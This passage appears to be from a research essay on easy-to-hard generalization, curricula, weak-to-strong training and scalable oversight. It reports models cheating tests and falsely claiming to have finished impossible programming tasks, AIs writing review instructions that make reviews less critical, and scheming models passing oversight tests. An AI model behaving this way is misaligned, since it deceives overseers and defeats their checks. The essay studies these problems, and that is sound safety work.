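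Results were similar for political statements. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method, including the probe trained on numbers, followed the statement's political leaning more closely than its accuracy. On hard problems without labels, people might not know such a feature was present, and they would have no answers to reveal it.

Another test mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgments, which have no correct answer. A good method would give them scores near the middle of the scale. All the methods were about as confident on the value judgments as on the mathematics. Benchmarks usually contain only questions with definite answers, so they cannot reveal this kind of overconfidence.

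One of the better results came from the 70-billion-parameter model, where the probe trained on number comparisons ranked a safe computer command above a malicious one 87 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the smaller model. Methods that trained on unlabeled commands did worse when almost all of those commands were safe. This didn't affect the probe because it never used them.

Canavan and colleagues also relied on answers that would be unavailable in a real application. They chose which layer to probe based on how well one of the unsupervised methods performed on GSM8K. For probes that train without labels, they used the test answers to decide which end of the scale meant "true". This conveys only one bit, but flipping the scale turns a probe that ranks true statements above false ones 40 percent of the time into one that does so 60 percent of the time.

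Their main worry is that failures on real tasks could stay hidden. If developers used such a method to detect an AI system breaking the law in ways people would not notice, they would have no answer key to show that the method had stopped working. One partial remedy is to test models on questions that nobody can answer during training but that later events or discoveries settle. This would leave out questions that are never settled.

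### An audit checklist

These questions cover the main ways answers to hard problems can affect an easy-only experiment. The responses apply to the reinforcement-learning runs by Sun and colleagues that used answers to easy problems and an evaluator trained on easy problems.

| Question | Answer for Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Did training use any hard label, including as a reward? | No. They mark their runs with hard answers as not strictly easy-to-hard. |
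| Did hard answers help choose a checkpoint or setting? | Yes. Validation problems from all five levels decided when to stop. |
| Could the pretraining text have contained hard answers? | Yes. MATH appeared in 2021, and the base model had trained on mathematical text. |
| Did sorting the problems by difficulty require their answers? | No. The levels come from human ratings of contest problems. |
| Did a model that may have learned from hard solutions write the demonstrations? | Yes. GPT-4 and ChatGPT wrote them. |
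| Could people label the hard test problems? | Yes. Every test problem has a known answer. |

These runs are still easy-only training rather than a curriculum, because no hard answer entered the loss or the reward. Some runs included hard questions, but without labels. However, the runs also used a hard-labeled validation set, so a developer would need roughly 270 hard answers to repeat them exactly. A developer could realistically collect that many when hard labels are expensive, but not when nobody has them.

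Choosing the checkpoints by accuracy on levels 1 to 3 would remove the need for those answers. If the researchers still have the saved models, this would require only new validation scores. Ruling out the influence of pretraining and of the models that wrote the solutions would take a new experiment.

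## How discussions of scalable oversight confuse the two regimes

"Training from easy to hard" describes a schedule, while "generalizing from easy to hard" describes success on problems harder than the labeled ones. Because the phrases look alike, readers can mistake a result about schedules for evidence about problems that nobody labeled.

The word "generalization" also has two meanings. In machine learning it ordinarily means success on new examples from the distribution the model trained on. Bengio and colleagues' shape network, for example, trained on labeled rectangles, ellipses and triangles, then classified new images of the same three shapes. In papers on oversight, the word usually means success on a kind of problem that had no labels in training. Researchers can find that a curriculum improves generalization in the first sense without measuring it in the second.

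### An ordering result among easy-only studies

Sun and colleagues clearly define easy-to-hard generalization as a setting with no human supervision on the harder tasks. Their review of earlier work on it begins with easy-only studies, including one in which BERT, an early language model, did poorly on common-sense reasoning after training only on easy data. The review ends with iterative machine teaching, a theory that they say justifies the claim that "training classifiers from easy to hard examples" improves generalization.

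A classifier trained from easy to hard examples trains on the hard examples too. Sun and colleagues describe the theory as being about a sequence, so it gives no reason to expect success when the hard examples have no labels. Weiyang Liu co-wrote their paper and was also the lead author of the machine-teaching paper, so they are unlikely to have misread the theory. The shared wording may have made it look relevant.

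The mistake does not affect their experiments, which do not depend on that theory. But someone looking for theoretical support for easy-only training could conclude from that paragraph that a proof exists.

The same review correctly uses the term for another method that involves a sequence. In least-to-most prompting, a language model breaks a complex problem into a series of easier subproblems while answering, not during training. Sun and colleagues call the result easy-to-hard generalization because the model solves problems harder than the examples in its prompt.

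### Can easy-only results contradict curriculum results?

Hase and colleagues explicitly separate the two regimes, but later write that their results "contrast notably with past work in curriculum learning and compositional generalization", citing Bengio and colleagues for curriculum learning. They think the results differ probably because Llama-2-70b learned much more in pretraining than the models in that older work.

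A high SGR cannot contradict a benefit from ordering training data from easy to hard, because its calculation doesn't include a curriculum run. Hase and colleagues had no curriculum run to compare.

Hase and colleagues could have compared their results with the easy-only control in the 2009 paper, where training on the easy shapes alone gave poor results. That control has the same design as their experiments, and pretraining is a plausible explanation for the different results. But the control was a side check in a paper mainly about the order of training examples, and Hase and colleagues don't mention it.

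The contrast with research on compositional generalization is more direct, because that research tests networks on combinations of steps missing from training. But Hase and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that their results are "not inconsistent" with the earlier findings. SGR can be high even when a model fails most of the hard problems.

Hase and colleagues also suggest that good easy-to-hard generalization might reduce the need for carefully engineered curricula. This could be true for someone who has hard labels and finds that they add little. But a developer with only easy labels couldn't have built such a curriculum.

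### "Scalable oversight" as a problem and as a method

Papers differ on whether easy-only training is an approach to scalable oversight or an alternative to it. Hase and colleagues treat the question of how to train on easy data for hard tasks as an example of the scalable oversight problem. Sun and colleagues also present their work as a response to that problem, but they distinguish it from research on improving human oversight. Bowkis and colleagues use "scalable oversight" only for methods that improve the training signal on hard tasks, and they treat generalization as the alternative.

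The Alignment Forum post *Is weak-to-strong generalization an alignment technique* objects to this shift. It describes scalable oversight as a problem for which people might propose methods, and weak-to-strong generalization as a model of that problem. It argues that calling either one an alignment strategy is "a type error". It also points out that when researchers propose combining the two, the weak-to-strong part is sometimes only the hope that a powerful model will generalize well from imperfect labels.

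The ambiguity affects how people might read Hase and colleagues' conclusion that "the scalable oversight problem may be easier than previously thought". Their results are relevant if "scalable oversight" means training models on tasks that people struggle to judge. But they are not evidence that methods for helping human judges are effective, because no judge received help in the experiments.

Even as a claim about the problem, the conclusion depends on why the labels are missing. Hase and colleagues hope that their findings will reduce the expert time needed to train models for medicine, law and engineering. In those fields, labels are often missing mainly because they are expensive, and the conclusion may not extend to questions that no expert can answer.

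Among these passages, only Sun and colleagues' sentence on machine teaching uses a result about the order of training examples to support claims of success without hard labels. One sentence is too little evidence to judge how common this mistake is. The looser use of "scalable oversight" appears in several of the texts and probably causes more misunderstanding.

### Relying on transfer or producing labels

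Bowkis and colleagues consider how to train AI agents for research tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong. They see two options. Developers can train the agents on related tasks that people can supervise, trusting that the ability will carry over, or they can use an oversight protocol to get a better training signal on the hard tasks themselves.

One example of a hard task is designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. Predicting the results of existing honesty tests is a related task that is easier to supervise, because those results are known. A model that learned to predict them might have learned what drives models' behavior, which would also help it design new experiments. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, it may have learned only how models behave on bad tests. People who cannot evaluate the new experiments could not tell which of these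 it had learned.

The "easy" task in this example is easier to check but may not be easier to do. Predicting how a model will behave on a test could be harder than designing a plausible-looking test. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Ansh Radhakrishnan similarly argues that designing secure cryptography might be as difficult as AI safety research, even though people can evaluate cryptography better because they have worked on it for longer. He would therefore train models on difficult subjects that people can judge well and hope that the ability carries over to safety research.

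That hope concerns transfer between subjects, which experiments on difficulty within a single subject do not test. Radhakrishnan expects transfer between subjects to be easier and thinks it would probably be enough for most of the early work on making very powerful AI safe. He bases this on intuition and expects less from a bigger jump, such as from cryptography to population ethics.

The other option is to produce labels for the hard tasks. In debate, two models argue opposing sides before a judge, who might be able to decide the whole question by checking one crucial step. A simpler version of debate gives the judge a model's criticisms of the answer. In amplification, a person divides a task into parts and gives some of them to AI assistants. If any of these methods yields reliable labels, developers can put the hard tasks at the end of a curriculum and test whether the order of training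 matters.

Changing the training order would not correct errors in labels produced by debate or an assisted judge, because the last stage would still train the model to match those labels.

Bowkis and colleagues give two reasons why current protocols may produce wrong verdicts on safety research. After a question is divided, some parts may still require difficult judgments, such as how relevant an experiment on one model is to another. Even if people judge every part correctly, they may combine the answers incorrectly.

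A judge could correctly assess each paper on a new model's safety and still approve a dangerous model. Suppose ten papers each double the odds that the model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). Starting from even odds, ten independent papers would raise the odds to 1,024 to 1, leaving about a 0.1 percent chance of scheming. But if all ten depend on the same uncertain assumption, together they might provide no more evidence than one paper. The odds would then be 2 to 1, and the chance of scheming 33 percent.

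Progress on producing such labels has been slow. Jan Leike, who co-wrote the weak-to-strong paper, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that his group had made little progress on hard tasks without clear criteria, despite focusing its oversight research on them for much of 2025. The group's best guess is that the labeled tasks it has of this kind do not benefit from reasoning, so its methods have little to improve. If so, the tasks available for experiments may differ from the ones that matter.

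Developers could also use an oversight protocol only for testing. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that training on an easier task and using the protocol to check whether the ability carried over might be more efficient than training on the protocol's verdicts. The training would still be easy-only, but the developer would have some evidence about whether it had worked on the hard tasks.

### Will broader reinforcement learning carry over?

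Some people expect reinforcement learning on a growing range of tasks to make such labels less necessary. Bowkis and colleagues trace the claim to Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares reinforcement learning today with pretraining in the late 2010s. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow range of text and did not generalize well to other kinds. GPT-2 was trained on text from across the web and could do things nobody had trained it to do, such as continuing a list of house sizes and prices with a rough linear regression.

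Amodei says that reinforcement learning began with simple tasks such as competition mathematics, then expanded to programming and is now expanding to many others. He expects generalization to increase as the range of tasks grows. His argument depends on the variety of the tasks rather than their order, although the sequence resembles a curriculum. For any task without a reliable reward, he is describing easy-only training, even if the training tasks are very difficult.

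Amodei is less sure about tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental discovery like CRISPR, or writing a novel. When Patel suggests that this doubt implies a lack of faith in generalization, Amodei replies that Anthropic already sees "substantial generalization" from verifiable tasks to others, and that he is almost certain there is a reliable path. He worries that some abilities will not carry over, even if many do. He gives no measurements in that part of the interview.

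His examples also differ from the tasks that concern Bowkis and colleagues. Readers can judge a novel, and later experiments can confirm a discovery. Verification may be slow, expensive or a matter of taste, but people do not necessarily make systematic errors. If a model learned to write good novels, that would be weak evidence that it could also assess the safety of its successor.

Bowkis and colleagues offer another explanation for models' success at tasks like writing. People can recognize good writing, so developers can train on human feedback or on a model's criticism of its own work. That success may therefore come from training on similar tasks with usable labels. They think broader training is unlikely to work on the research tasks they discuss, because human feedback on those tasks is unreliable.

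Their explanation weakens the evidence for Amodei's claim but does not refute it. If learning from mathematics and programming does carry over to research judgment, the quality of human feedback on research would not matter. Testing a commercial model that was also trained on human preferences can't settle whether it carries over. A useful experiment would train a model by reinforcement learning only on tasks that can be checked automatically, then test it on tasks that experts can judge but that were not rewarded in training. Varying the number of different training tasks would show whether breadth helps.

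Accounts of current models suggest that what they learn in training carries over only partly to other tasks. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* mostly agrees with Amodei but adds that performance is often worse outside the tasks used in training. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), by Ryan Greenblatt, describes work on hard-to-check tasks where he later found that the AI had achieved much less than it first appeared to. Asking a second copy of the AI to review the work helped, but when AIs set up the reviews themselves, their instructions sometimes made the reviews less critical.

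Bowkis and colleagues also cite developers' own reports of how their models behave on impossible programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29 percent of samples. Programming is one of the easiest subjects to check automatically, so extensive training with automatic checks evidently did not ensure honest behavior when success was impossible. Neither figure shows how the models would behave if they were trained on a broader range of tasks.

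### Training on a weaker supervisor's labels

Weak-to-strong training fits neither regime, because the hard problems have labels but many are wrong. Burns and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The strong model succeeds if it learns the intended task without learning the supervisor's mistakes.

| Approach | Labels on hard problems | What has to go right |
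|---|---|---|
| Curriculum | Reliable | The order has to improve learning |
| Easy-only training | None | Learning has to carry over from easy problems |
| Weak-to-strong training | Often wrong | The model must not copy the errors |
| Debate or assisted judging | Produced with AI help | The help has to make the labels reliable |

If the supervisor labels only the problems it is confident about, and labels them correctly, weak-to-strong training becomes easy-only training. Radhakrishnan notes that training might still work well under those conditions.

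Results from the two approaches are easy to confuse because the usual measures look alike. Burns and colleagues report the performance gap recovered, or PGR, which uses the weak supervisor's score as its lower reference point:

PGR = (A_student − A_supervisor) / (A_ceiling − A_supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor scores 50 percent, the strong model scores 65 percent after training on the supervisor's labels, and it would score 70 percent after training on correct labels. PGR is 15/20, or 75 percent. But if the strong model scored 66 percent before training, the weak labels made it worse. Recovery measured from that untrained score, as in SGR, is −1/4, or −25 percent. Hase and colleagues chose the untrained model as their baseline because untrained strong models greatly outperformed trained weak ones in their experiments.

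### Training that mixes the regimes

Radhakrishnan regards oversight protocols and weak-to-strong methods as compatible approaches to the same problem, and thinks researchers should combine them freely. In one of his proposals, a person uses a model's criticisms to choose the better of two answers, and records how confident they are in the choice. Researchers then train an evaluator either on the confident comparisons alone or on all of them, with an added incentive to make confident predictions.

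The criticisms may let the person judge problems that would otherwise be too hard. If the evaluator trains only on confident comparisons, the remaining problems have no labels, and success on them depends on transfer. If it trains on every comparison, some labels on the hardest problems will probably be wrong, as in weak-to-strong training. The choice of which data to keep therefore decides which kind of generalization the developer relies on.

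*Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* (Leike, 2023) lists more combinations. Developers could train a strong evaluator on people's judgments of some debates, then use it to assess new ones. They could also use oversight where it works and rely on generalization elsewhere, such as on tasks where checking an answer is no easier than producing it.

Leike roughly estimates how much each method might contribute. His target is models with up to about 10,000 times the effective pretraining compute of a human-level model, or four factors of ten. He calls this target an educated guess with large uncertainty. Simple weak-to-strong training might cover one factor of ten, and the fact that checking is easier than solving might cover another one or two. Scalable oversight or other methods would have to cover the remaining one or two.

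Developers could reasonably object that the distinction between a curriculum and easy-only training has little practical value, because one training run may include reliable labels, weak labels and unlabeled questions. Better oversight may also make it possible to label problems later that have no labels now.

Many training runs do not belong wholly to one regime. But at any given time, each problem either has a reliable label or does not, and a score on the problems with reliable labels does not measure success on the rest. Suppose assisted judges can reliably label 600 of 1,000 hard questions. A developer trains on 500 of the 600 at the end of a curriculum, and the model answers 80 of the other 100 correctly. That 80 percent is a good estimate of the model's accuracy on questions the judges can label, but it could be far too high for the 400 they cannot.

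Better oversight would at least let the developer test transfer on some of the remaining questions. If judges later became able to label 200 of the 400, the developer could grade the answers the model gave before those labels existed and calculate the transfer effect. But those 200 are probably easier to check than the other 200, so the result might be too optimistic for the rest.

Oversight can also seem to improve without becoming more accurate. If persuasive criticisms make judges more confident but no better at judging, more hard questions will enter the training set with wrong labels. Researchers can test for this by giving non-experts AI help on questions that experts can already answer, which is called sandwiching. Radhakrishnan recommends such tests when models are not scheming, but warns that a scheming model could behave well on them and still cause problems in practice.

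Leike similarly worries about relying on generalization where nobody can check. He calls it a "leap of faith" and says he is not a fan of it. He argues that very capable models would probably recognize when people were taking that leap, which would make it a natural point for a model to turn against them.
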